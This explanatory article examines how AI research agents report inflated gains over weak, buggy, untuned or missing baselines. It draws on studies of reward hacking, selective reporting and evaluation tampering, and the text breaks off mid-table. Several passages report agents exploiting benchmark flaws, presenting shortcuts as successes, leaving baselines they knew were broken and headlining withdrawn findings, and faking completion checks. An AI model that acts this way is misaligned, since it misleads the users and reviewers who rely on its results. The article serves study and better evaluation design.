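# How AI research agents win against weak or broken baselines, and how to build baselines that remove the incentive

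## How a research agent is scored against a baseline

Most findings in machine learning are comparisons. A researcher who proposes a new way to train a model runs it on some task and reports the difference between its score and that of an existing method. The existing method, or the code that implements it, is the baseline, and a new method must beat its score.

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. In practice, it is a language model that issues commands to a computer, reads the output and issues more commands. Users usually judge it as they would judge a new method, by how far its result beats the baseline. That margin depends on the new method and the baseline, and the agent may have worked on both.

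### One loop of an automated experiment

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (March 2026) is a small, complete example. Its agent spends the night trying to improve the training of a small language model on one graphics processor (GPU). The setup has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring function, and it stays fixed. The second contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, which the human writes and revises.

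The agent first reads the files and runs the training program once, unaltered, to get the baseline. It then edits the program to try an idea, trains for exactly five minutes and reads the score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise goes back to the previous version. After a crash, it tries a few repairs and then drops the idea. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred a night.

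The score is the model's validation bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text on which it has not trained. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, the evaluation function adds up the prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) over a fixed amount of text, converts the total into bits and divides by the length of the text:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

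A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes keeps the score comparable between models that cut text into longer or shorter pieces. The five-minute limit also helps make runs comparable by holding training time constant whatever the agent changes. But a faster GPU processes more text in five minutes, so Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable. A baseline figure copied from someone else's computer would therefore be useless here.

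The rule for keeping an edit fits on one line. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) applies the same loop to a model that outlines solar panels in images. Write c for the current training program, m(c) for its validation score after an hour of training (higher is better in this case) and Δ for a proposed edit. The edit stays only if

m(c + Δ) > m(c)

After its first success, the agent competes with its own latest version. But the headline improvement compares the last program with the first, so it is the sum of all the gains kept along the way. A gain from fixing a fault in the starting program counts as much as an equal gain from a new idea.

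One of Karpathy's progress charts, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. The first labelled point is the baseline, and the next few include a halved batch size and a longer cool-down at the end of training. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a two-day run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Some critics replied that this was little more than AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large laboratories have used for years. They are partly right, since many of the edits are changes to settings. But unlike a conventional search, which varies quantities that a person has listed beforehand, an agent rewrites code, possibly including the parts that determine how the comparison runs.

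Training results also depend slightly on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, so an agent can deliberately rerun nearly identical training until chance produces a good score. Partly for this reason, careful experimenters keep a held-out test, which is data or runs that the agent never sees while working and that are used only for the final score. The validation text in autoresearch is not held out in this sense, because the agent reads the score on it after every run and chooses its edits accordingly, even though the model never trains on it. Karpathy did check the 20 changes outside the loop by applying them to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study of agents that modified a small image-and-text model, recommends a stricter check in which a human freezes the agent's edit and runs the final confirmation, so that the agent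 cannot develop its method on the held-out items.

### What the result is compared with

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) adapts the autoresearch instructions to small prediction problems on tables of numbers. Its instructions include a made-up log to show the agent the format. In this log, the starting program has an error of 0.742. A linear model lowers the error to 0.181, and the agent keeps it. Averaging by group gives 0.812, which the agent discards, and a fourth attempt crashes. The fall from 0.742 to 0.181 would show only that a linear model beats the starting program, which may have been a placeholder. "Beats the baseline" can mean at least five different things.

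The easiest baseline to beat is a trivial predictor, a rule that learns nothing from the inputs, such as always guessing the most common class. If nine scans in ten are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 90% of the time, and a model at 91% has learned very little. Prasad and colleagues built one task in which no agent can honestly expect to beat the trivial predictor's 50%, because the labels are random and unrelated to the inputs. An agent that consistently reports more than 50%, beyond sampling noise, has fitted its answers to the particular labels in the public test.

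The next stronger baseline is a simple model, such as a linear regression. Beating it shows that a new method's added complexity improves results. Most readers, though, will take "baseline" to mean the best existing method. Only a comparison with that method can show whether an agent has made a discovery or just written a program that works. It also takes the most work, because someone has to find the method, implement it correctly and tune it.

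An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes, so the baseline is the method without that part. The keep-if-better rule compares the program with and without each edit when the agent adds it, which is close to an ablation of that edit. But it doesn't show that every edit still contributes to the finished program, because a later edit may have made an earlier one unnecessary. Prasad and colleagues used instructions that encourage the agent to try removing things and describe a removal that leaves the score equal as a good result, but the same instructions later say to discard any edit whose score is equal or worse.

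The last reference is a human's result. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven research-engineering tasks, and tested AI agents under the same conditions. Which side scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. A claim that an agent is "better than a human expert" is therefore incomplete without the amount of time the human had. The agents ran on models from 2024, so these scores don't measure current ability.

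### Who supplies the baseline and who runs it

One party can write a baseline and another can run it. The harness is the code that runs an agent's submissions, measures them and records the score. The safest arrangement is for the task's author to write the baseline and the harness to run it where the agent can't access it.

In KernelBench, a benchmark for fast GPU code, the task's author supplies the baseline. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the agent receives reference modules in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and writes replacements for them. The score depends on whether the replacement gives the same numerical results and how much faster it runs. The agent doesn't choose the reference code, but a speedup means less if that code is slow.

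In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents designed new benchmarks and wrote a reference solution for their own tasks. The harness ran each solution against the real grader and returned the submission if the solution scored below 0.9, so an agent could not simply claim that its reference worked.

In autoresearch, the human supplies a strong starting program, but the agent runs it. The agent and harness are also less separate than the three-file layout suggests. The scoring function is in the file that the agent must not edit, but the training file, which the agent edits freely, calls that function, enforces the time limit and prints the result. *karpathy/autoresearch* notes that nothing technical stops the agent from deleting the time limit or tampering with the evaluation. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch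 as a test task, lists what the agent must not change, including the time budget, the amount of evaluation text, the data loader and the scoring function, but these rules are still only instructions in a prompt. In the solar-panel project, by contrast, the agent cannot edit the evaluator and can start training only through a wrapper that enforces the time limit and prints the score.

It is less clear how much the looser arrangement matters in practice. Prasad and colleagues ran the original autoresearch with five different agents and saw no cheating, even after they added pressure and set unattainable targets. They attribute this to its clear instructions and its requirement that agents log every experiment, including failures. However, they ran few trials, and the agents had a sound baseline from the start.

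An agent has much more freedom when the task comes with no baseline code. Suppose a user asks whether a new training method improves on a published one. The agent must implement both methods, choose their settings, decide how many times to run each, and write the results table. Any fault that lowers the baseline's score raises the agent's apparent gain, and no one else has worked on the code.

### Mistake, carelessness and knowing exploitation

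Suppose an existing method reaches 80% accuracy when properly implemented and tuned, but an agent reports 74% for this baseline and 78% for its own method. The reported results show a gain of four percentage points, but a fair comparison would show a loss of two.

The 74% could be an honest mistake. The agent may have written the baseline from a published description and left out a data preparation step, with nothing in its work to suggest that it noticed. It could also be careless practice, where the code is correct but the agent ran the baseline once on default settings after forty rounds of tuning its own method, which a competent researcher would know to be unfair. Or the agent could have seen the baseline reach 80% in an earlier run, written that this would wipe out the gain, and reported the weaker run. The table and the size of the error are the same in all three cases. NIST, the US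 standards agency, similarly holds that when a model cheats in an AI evaluation, the validity of the measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

Reward hacking, broadly defined, is getting a high score in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure. This definition can include accidents, though researchers differ on whether they should count. Prasad and colleagues told their judges to count a submission that exploits a flaw in the benchmark, whether the agent did so deliberately or through ordinary optimisation. The monitor instructions in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) exclude honest mistakes, even when the visible score is high. The broad definition is useful for deciding whether to believe a result, and the narrower one for deciding whether to trust the agent with the next task. Rates of reward hacking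 from studies that define it differently are not directly comparable.

Telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the results table. In Li and colleagues' formal account, the final score depends only on the state in which the agent leaves its working environment, while hacking depends on how the agent reached that state. A judge therefore needs the whole record of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs.

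A review starts with the code, which shows what ran and can reveal a missing preparation step or mismatched settings. But the same faulty line can be accidental or deliberate, and some exploits don't appear in the submitted code. In the coin-flip task, both of the AI judges used by Prasad and colleagues classified 41 runs as reward hacking. The judges didn't find the exploit directly visible in the code of any of these runs, so they had to rely on the run histories.

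Logs show how many runs each side got, in what order, and whether a better baseline result was left out of the report. They are most useful when the harness writes them. The monitors in *Hacking or Just Failing?* treat all text by the agent as untrusted and check its claims against an event log kept by the host machine. A baseline flaw that recurs also suggests that the agent knew about it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the answer in a hidden file, and a model that had read the file once almost always did so again. Repetition alone does not prove knowledge, though, because a copied bug also repeats.

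The third kind of evidence, the agent's written reasoning, is the most direct and the easiest to misread. Prasad and colleagues took the 681 runs that both judges had labelled as reward hacking and had another model classify what the agents wrote about their methods. In 42.7% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. In 16.6%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway. Another 33.0% contained only general remarks about overfitting, and 6.8% showed no awareness at all. The reward-hacking label therefore covered everything from accident to knowing exploitation.

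How agents describe a shortcut also depends on the prompt. Prasad and colleagues compared matched runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without an explicit rule against it. With the rule, the share of agents that described the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that called it invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. An agent that doesn't mention a flaw may therefore have missed it, or may have noticed it but not been prompted to bring it up.

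## Why the score rewards a weak baseline

In the example of the 74% baseline, the fault added six points to the agent's apparent gain, whatever the agent intended. This follows from how people calculate a gain:

reported gain = new method's score − baseline's score

The reported gain grows when the method's score rises or the baseline's score falls, and it is the same either way. The scoring rule therefore gives an agent an incentive to leave a weak baseline alone, though the agent may not act on it.

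### Four parts of a reported gain

Let M be the new method's average score over many seeds under agreed conditions. Let B be the baseline's average score under the same conditions, after someone has implemented it correctly and tuned it with reasonable care. The true gain is M − B.

An experiment rarely yields M and B themselves. The baseline as run may fall below B by some amount S, the baseline shortfall. Either score may contain luck (L), because the agent ran something several times and kept the best result. Either may also contain a measurement effect (E), for instance because the agent trained one method for longer or tested it on easier examples. So

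method's reported score = M + L₁ + E₁

baseline's reported score = B − S + L₂ + E₂

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

reported gain = (M − B) + S + (L₁ − L₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

The reported gain is the sum of the true gain, the baseline shortfall, luck from selection, and the effect of unequal measurement. Luck and measurement effects cancel on average if the method and the baseline get the same number of tries and the same conditions, but the shortfall remains. All four parts count equally, so a point lost by the baseline raises the reported gain as much as a point gained by the method.

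Suppose the new method scores 72 and the baseline scores 65, but the baseline would score 70 if run properly, with luck and measurement equal on both sides. The reported gain is 7 points, of which 2 come from the better method and 5 from the badly run baseline. An agent that finds and fixes the fault uses time and computing power, and its reported gain drops from 7 to 2. To report a gain of 7 again, it would have to raise its own method's score from 72 to 77. That probably takes a new idea, while leaving the baseline at 65 takes no work.

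The decomposition takes the choice of baseline as given, so a gain can be true in this sense and still be unimpressive. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents improved on all 20 published baselines in a set of scientific prediction tasks. One of the largest gains was in finding cones in images of Mars, where Claude Opus replaced the original object detector, RetinaNet, with another existing detector, Faster R-CNN, and raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4. The RetinaNet baseline may have had no shortfall, but a comparison with a properly run Faster R-CNN would presumably have shown little or no gain. The paper itself describes the agents' work as "auto-engineering, not auto-research". Choosing an easy baseline raises the score just as a faulty baseline does, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many agent-written papers compare mainly with older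 or easier methods.

### Uneven debugging

The incentive can bias results even if the agent never intends to deceive anyone, because the agent searches for bugs when a result is disappointing but not when it is welcome. If the new method scores 65, the idea seems to have failed and the agent looks for the cause, but if the baseline scores 65, the comparison looks good and the agent moves on.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the code on each side has a probability p of containing a bug that costs d points. The agent finds and fixes a bug in its own method with probability q₁ and a bug in the baseline with probability q₂. Compared with two bug-free programs, the reported gain is then too high by an average of

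p × d × (q₁ − q₂)

An agent's method and its baseline might each have a 30% chance of containing a bug that lowers the score by ten points. If the agent catches 90% of the bugs in its own method but only 30% of those in the baseline, it overstates its gain by 1.8 points on average. If it checked both equally carelessly, it would still make many errors, but they would not favour its own method on average, so the bias comes entirely from the difference in scrutiny.

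Human researchers know this problem well. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), a guide for computer scientists, describes a researcher who expects a change to speed up a system. The researcher readily accepts measurements that show a speedup, but inspects every step of the experiment if the changed system comes out slower than the baseline.

*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested the idea in a randomised experiment on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six teaching programmes that had all raised test scores, then analysed made-up data on a similar programme. The data used 99 to mark a missing test score, as the accompanying notes explained. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s got a clearly wrong answer, which was set at random to be either a positive effect,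 as expected, or a negative one. The correct answer was about zero in both cases.

Among applicants who could run a basic regression, 7.8% caught the error when it produced the expected result. An unexpected result raised the detection rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of almost 20%, with a p-value of about 0.05. This effect is modest, since about nine in ten applicants missed the error either way. Stronger programmers seemed no less prone to the bias, though the subgroups were too small to be sure. The experiment varied whether the result was expected, not whether it benefited the applicant, and Ferman and Finamor only conjecture that the bias extends to favourable results. For a research agent, the expected result is usually also the favourable one, because the agent proposes methods it expects to win.

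The direct evidence on agents is less controlled. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues count an agent's ability to diagnose a failed idea from the training logs, fix the settings and rerun it as a strength. The agent doesn't have the same reason to investigate a baseline that does badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents received conflicting reviews of their draft papers from several AI tools. Both gave too much weight to the one lenient acceptance and cited it in their final reports, although their own reviews of the drafts had been much harsher.

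Sometimes an agent finds the fault in the baseline and still doesn't repair it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compared a simple statistical model with a neural network baseline at forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems. The agent reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its own review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a naive forecast as a second baseline would have taken little effort. The agent did neither, and it opened its abstract with the 22.4% figure. Fei and colleagues see nothing dishonest in the experiment itself, since the agent used a real dataset,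 split it in time order and trained both kinds of model. They object that anyone who reads only the abstract gets a claim that the agent had already withdrawn.

In 660 of Fei and colleagues' 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem during its own review and then reported the unrevised conclusion. That count includes every kind of flaw, and an AI judge assigned the labels, so it doesn't measure how often agents leave baselines broken. It does show that agents often notice a fault without repairing it. Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in these systems forces the agent to change its report in response to the review.

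General sloppiness could explain some of this without any bias towards the new method. *Into the Unknown* (2026) lists lenient self-checking as a common failing of agents. In one case, an agent's checking program reported 41 of 41 runs complete although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. A version of Ferman and Finamor's design could separate sloppiness from bias by planting the same bug in the baseline for half the runs and in the new method for the other half, then comparing how often the agent fixes it in each.

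### Scores that measure a share of a gap

Some studies report a gap-closed score, which is the share of the distance between a low reference score and a high one that a method covers:

gap-closed score = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The version most relevant to research agents is "performance gap recovered", or PGR, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). That paper asks how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and it compares three scores. The weak score belongs to the supervising model. The weak-to-strong score belongs to a strong model that learned from the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on the correct answers. Then

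PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Wen and colleagues scored their research agents directly on PGR.

Dividing by the gap makes results easier to compare across tasks, but it also makes the score depend on two reference runs instead of one. Take a method at 70, a baseline at 60 and a ceiling at 80:

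(70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.50

If the baseline would have reached 65 when run properly, the correct score is lower:

(70 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 0.33

If instead the baseline stays at 60 but someone stops the ceiling model's training too early, so that it reaches only 75, the score rises:

(70 − 60) / (75 − 60) = 0.67

A study with both faults would report 0.67 when the correct figure was 0.33, without any change to the method.

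Differentiating the formula gives the general rule. Let G be the gap-closed score and D the gap between ceiling and baseline. Raising the method's result by one point adds 1/D to the score. Lowering the baseline by one point adds about (1 − G)/D, and lowering the ceiling by one point adds about G/D. A weak baseline therefore inflates the score most when the method has closed little of the gap, and a weak ceiling inflates it most when the method has closed most of the gap. When the method has closed half the gap, lowering either one by a point adds about half as much as improving the method by a point.

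The ceiling is another trained model, so a method can outperform it. In one table on mathematics problems, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives 11.4% accuracy for the weak model and 19.6% for the ceiling. The best method reached 21.8%, for a PGR of 127%. The method may have been better than training on correct answers, or the ceiling model may have had room to improve, and we can't tell which from the PGR alone. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling was only 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy moved the PGR by about 12 percentage points.

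A narrow gap magnifies noise too. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) therefore uses only tasks on which the strong model beats the weak one by at least four standard errors. This guards against gaps due to chance, but it doesn't filter out a broken baseline, which widens the gap and makes the task more likely to pass.

Softer formulas reduce this sensitivity but don't remove it. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks published in September 2026, also scores each result relative to a baseline and a strong reference solution. For scores with no fixed upper limit, it computes u, the agent's improvement over the baseline divided by the reference solution's improvement. In the simplest case, the reward is u / (1 + u), so matching the baseline earns 0 and matching the reference earns 0.5. With the numbers above,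 the reward is 0.33 as run, 0.25 with the proper baseline and 0.40 with the weak reference. However, the baseline and reference scores are fixed parts of the task, so a badly chosen one would distort the results, but the agent could not gain by neglecting it.

### Training, selection and instruction

The incentive can affect what an agent reports in three ways, only one of which requires training the agent on the score.

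Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before receiving a high reward. Suppose two training runs produce the same 72-point method. In the first, the agent leaves the baseline at 65 and receives a reward of 7. In the second, it repairs the baseline, raising it to 70, and receives 2. A common type of algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 4.5, so it strengthens everything the agent did in the first run and weakens everything it did in the second, including the repair. After many such updates, the agent may have learned to leave baselines alone without ever having reasoned about it.

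This kind of training is realistic. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* suggests that reinforcement learning could bring quick progress if there were a reliable judge of research quality. If the judge overlooked broken baselines, the training would favour agents that produced them. Agents can also learn to produce them without any reward, by copying other agents. This could happen, for example, if developers train later agents on the logs of earlier ones, as Wen and colleagues propose.

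Selection chooses among finished runs without changing the agent. Suppose 20 runs test the same idea, and in each the agent has a 10% chance of accidentally breaking the baseline. The chance that at least one run has a broken baseline is 88%. If a user then keeps the run with the largest reported gain, that run will probably have a broken baseline, even though every agent worked in good faith. Lucky random seeds add to the effect.

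The same process can degrade a whole field. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath argue that poor methods persist mainly because of incentives, and much less because researchers misunderstand statistics. In their simulation, selection acts on laboratories. According to *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, the model's central finding is that pressure to publish more can lower the quality of research and increase false discoveries. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, this happens when successful researchers pass on their methods, success depends on output, and higher output comes with less rigour. Methods then get worse even if nobody changes their behaviour strategically. Agents could meet the same conditions if developers copied the prompts and working habits of whichever agents reported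 the largest gains.

An instruction such as "beat the baseline" gives the agent a goal for that run. The closest evidence comes from statistics. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. This can happen without a deliberate search for a false result, because the 5% rate no longer holds once an agent looks at the data, tries a few analyses and revises them. An agent that decides how to implement and tune a baseline after seeing the scores has the same kind of freedom.

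Gunsilius and colleagues also reran agents on parts of a dataset to test whether they chose an analysis more often when its result looked favourable. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known economics paper, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time.

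An instruction can also change an agent's conclusions without much changing its numbers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), the prompt told agents to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. Claude Code's regression results stayed much the same, but it changed its verdicts on what they showed. Codex barely responded to the prompt. If this carries over to baselines, pressure to win might first affect which comparison an agent puts in the abstract. Human authors do this too. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), a review of research on fluid simulation, found articles that used a stronger baseline in the main text and a weaker one in the abstract.

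### Agents that were never trained on the score

One objection is that most agents have no incentive to report a larger gain. The size of the gain has no effect on a model whose developer never trained it on gains over a baseline, and the model has no career to advance.

The objection is right about training, and agents don't always do what would raise their score. The five agents that Prasad and colleagues ran on the original autoresearch did not cheat, even under pressure. Fei and colleagues describe another agent that pursued its score inefficiently. The score was the average over six problems, and one problem at −12.1 pulled it down. The agent identified that problem as the dominant one, but after one failed attempt it spent its effort raising a problem it had already won from 0.38 to 0.79.

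Selection favours weak baselines if some runs have weaker baselines than others and someone prefers large gains, even if the agent doesn't want anything. An instruction can also give the agent a goal that training didn't. Selection and goals are enough to bias comparisons by human researchers, whose brains nobody adjusts by reinforcement learning on benchmark scores. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) cites a survey of methods for processing molecular data, in which methods received better ratings in the papers that introduced them than in later, more neutral papers. The 2022 paper attributes such gaps partly to conscious or subconscious tuning of the method and of the study around it. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) adds that authors may unknowingly leave out the best competitors, and probably give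 the remaining ones less attention.

The objection holds in the narrow case where there is one run, the question is neutral, the agent wasn't trained on the score, and the user will report any result. Errors in the baseline could still make that comparison wrong, but only uneven debugging would push it in a predictable direction. Autoresearch falls outside this case because of its keep-if-better rule. Better training and more neutral prompts can weaken two of the routes. Selection would remain even if agents were perfectly honest, because honest agents also make mistakes, and the mistakes that weaken a baseline produce the largest reported gains.

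## Buggy, untuned and missing baselines in machine-learning experiments

An agent can weaken a baseline without meaning to in at least five ways. Four of them create a baseline shortfall: the agent can write a bug that raises no error, leave the baseline on default settings while tuning its own method, stop the baseline's training too early, or use a prompt or answer parser that makes the baseline look worse than it is. The agent can also leave out the method that would have beaten its own. Every number in the results table may then be correct, and rerunning the experiment will not reveal the omission.

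### Bugs that raise no error

The following training loop contains a well-known bug:

```
for inputs, answers in batches:
    loss = error(model(inputs), answers)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, and adds the result to the total from earlier steps. The training loop lacks the line that resets this total (`optimizer.zero_grad()`), so every update also includes the results from all earlier steps. The program still runs to the end and prints a plausible accuracy. Another common bug comes from an option that discards the last, incomplete batch of data. If the whole dataset is smaller than one batch, the model trains on no data.

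Counting the examples the model has processed exposes the empty dataset. A more general check is to compare the baseline's score with its published score under the same conditions, because any serious bug should make the two differ.

Agents can fix such bugs when asked. Both examples come from tasks that an agent wrote while building test benchmarks for Li and colleagues. The two models that tried the tasks scored between 87.5% and 100%. An AI reviewer objected that the bugs were so familiar that models had probably memorised the fixes. One of the finished benchmarks, SilentTrain Bench, uses less familiar defects from the histories of real machine-learning code. Each defect lets training finish but lowers the score, and the agent has up to 24 hours to write a patch that restores the score.

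An early version of SilentTrain Bench was too easy, and the model Muse Spark scored above 92 out of 100. Li and colleagues then split the project into two branches. In one, the agent kept revising the benchmark alone, and Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best version. In the other, a human told the agent to use jobs lasting several hours, complete source files instead of excerpts, and tests of how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on that version, and the score of a model that had played no part in the revisions fell from 83.8 to 48.8. Repair is therefore much less reliable in realistic code than in short excerpts. The solvers knew there was a bug to find, so these scores probably overstate how often agents would repair their own baselines. Each version had only ten tasks, and each model tried them once.

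Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, describe a silent bug that ruined a baseline. They had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers, from the idea to the manuscript. One attempt tried to improve Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. The agent rewrote the original TensorFlow code in PyTorch, but passed in placeholder rewards of zero instead of the real rewards from the test task, which was to swing up a pole on a moving cart. The part of Dreamer that estimates future reward therefore had nothing to learn from, while the rest of the program kept training.

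The baseline scored 95% below its established result, but the agent announced that it had validated its hypothesis because the new method matched the baseline. The new method was also broken, since a stray command had cut off the learning signal it depended on. A separate evaluation agent checked the baseline against established results and concluded that the comparison between the two methods was invalid. Another warning sign was a reported error of exactly zero, which real training almost never produces. Trehan and Chopra trace this kind of false success partly to agents that judge an experiment by their own summary files instead of the raw logs.

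This was the only one of the four attempts in which a broken baseline was a main factor. In an attempt on teamwork between game-playing agents, the coding agent kept returning to an unmaintained library, and the project never got past implementation. In an attempt on planning under uncertainty, the agent replaced the proposed planner with a simpler one. The new method and the baseline then both got perfect scores because the task was too easy to separate them.

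The remaining attempt produced a paper that was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. The agents originally tried to detect jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. This measure missed 85–98% of jailbreaks and consistently did worse than simpler baselines, so the agents rewrote the project as a report of that failure. Four attempts, all with models from 2025, can show how such failures happen but not how often.

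### Default settings and short training

An untuned baseline can have correct code. A reviewer can detect it by counting in the logs how many settings the agent tried for each method, a number that results tables usually leave out. The reviewer can also check whether the baseline's best setting lies at the edge of the range the agent tried, because a better one may then lie outside that range.

Trehan and Chopra found that their coding agent was particularly careless with settings when it implemented baselines. It made up values as it wrote the code instead of looking up the planned ones. They then kept all settings in one file and reminded the agent of the file in every task, but this only partly worked.

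Many human researchers have also compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and the usual choice for language models is AdamW. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned ten optimizers and compared them on models of four sizes. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Poor tuning does not explain the whole gap between the claims and these results, because the advantage also shrinks as models grow. But the study found that settings that suit one optimizer can be poor for another, so using identical settings does not make a comparison fair.

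Training a baseline for too short a time has a similar effect. The log shows fewer steps or examples than for the new method, or the baseline's error is still falling when training stops. The check is to let it run longer and see whether the score changes. Stopping both methods early does not solve the problem, because Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse before training ends. (In a race to train fastest, the opposite fault pays, since a starting schedule padded with unneeded training gives the agent something easy to cut.)

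Time limits give agents a reason to cut training short. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent often ran into them, and it treated a slow run as an error to fix. In long tasks, including rewriting baselines, it sometimes switched to a simpler program or to a "sample" or "test" mode meant for quick trials. A score from such a trial looks like any other score in a results table.

### Wrong prompts and answer parsers

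A language model can also score badly because the evaluation marks its correct answers wrong. Suppose a test has 100 mathematics problems, and the parser accepts an answer only if it is in a box. The original model solves 70 problems but omits the box on 20 of them, so it scores 50. After further training, it always uses the box but solves only 68, so it scores 68. The reported gain is 18 points, although the model has become slightly worse at mathematics. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would expose the fault within minutes, as would comparing the original model's score with its developer's published figure.

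Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, some of them with random rewards or a single training example. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was far below the official figure or the score from a standardised evaluation. The causes included prompt formats, answer parsing, sampling temperature and limits on answer length. In several cases, the model after training scored below the correct figure for the model before training, so a reported gain became a loss. Reinforcement learning may still have changed these models, but much of the measured improvement could be obtained by fixing the evaluation, without any training.

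Unequal prompts can distort a comparison even when the parser works. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find better ones. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and edges and using a particular optimisation package. The system reached its published result in three out of three runs with the hints, and in one out of three with a prompt that did little more than state the problem. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a rival system without the hints could easily look less efficient than it is. Comparing the prompts side by side would reveal the difference.

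Agents also make this kind of mistake. In the jailbreak project, some test prompts came with a separate context field. Trehan and Chopra's agent at first ignored that field and loaded the columns such datasets usually have, so the models would have received incomplete prompts. This fault would have affected every detection method in the study and did not necessarily favour the new one.

### Methods left out of the comparison

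The largest review of agent-written papers so far is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, which had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. Two human reviewers inspected each paper and its code and outputs. All three agents tended to choose older baselines even when their literature reviews mentioned newer ones.

Comparing the methods in the literature review, the experiment plan and the results table reveals this kind of omission. Some baselines were in the plan but never implemented in the code. At least one paper, by Kimi Code, reported baselines that the agent had never run.

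Comparing the lists doesn't help if the agent never found the relevant method. One paper by Claude Code studied how the steps of a data-cleaning pipeline affect one another. The work closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, which the paper neither cited nor compared against. Three AI reviewers had access to the code and instructions to look for at least two meaningful baselines and a fair comparison. They gave the paper an average of 5.33 out of 10, above Claude Code's average of about 4.6 across all its papers. A reviewer can confirm from the files that a paper's baselines are real, but has to search the literature to find out that the most important one is missing.

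The audit does not say how many of the 117 papers had a weak or missing baseline. Its percentages measure other problems, some of which overlap with this one:

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code | Does it concern baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or settings in the paper do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% | Sometimes, as with baselines that never ran |
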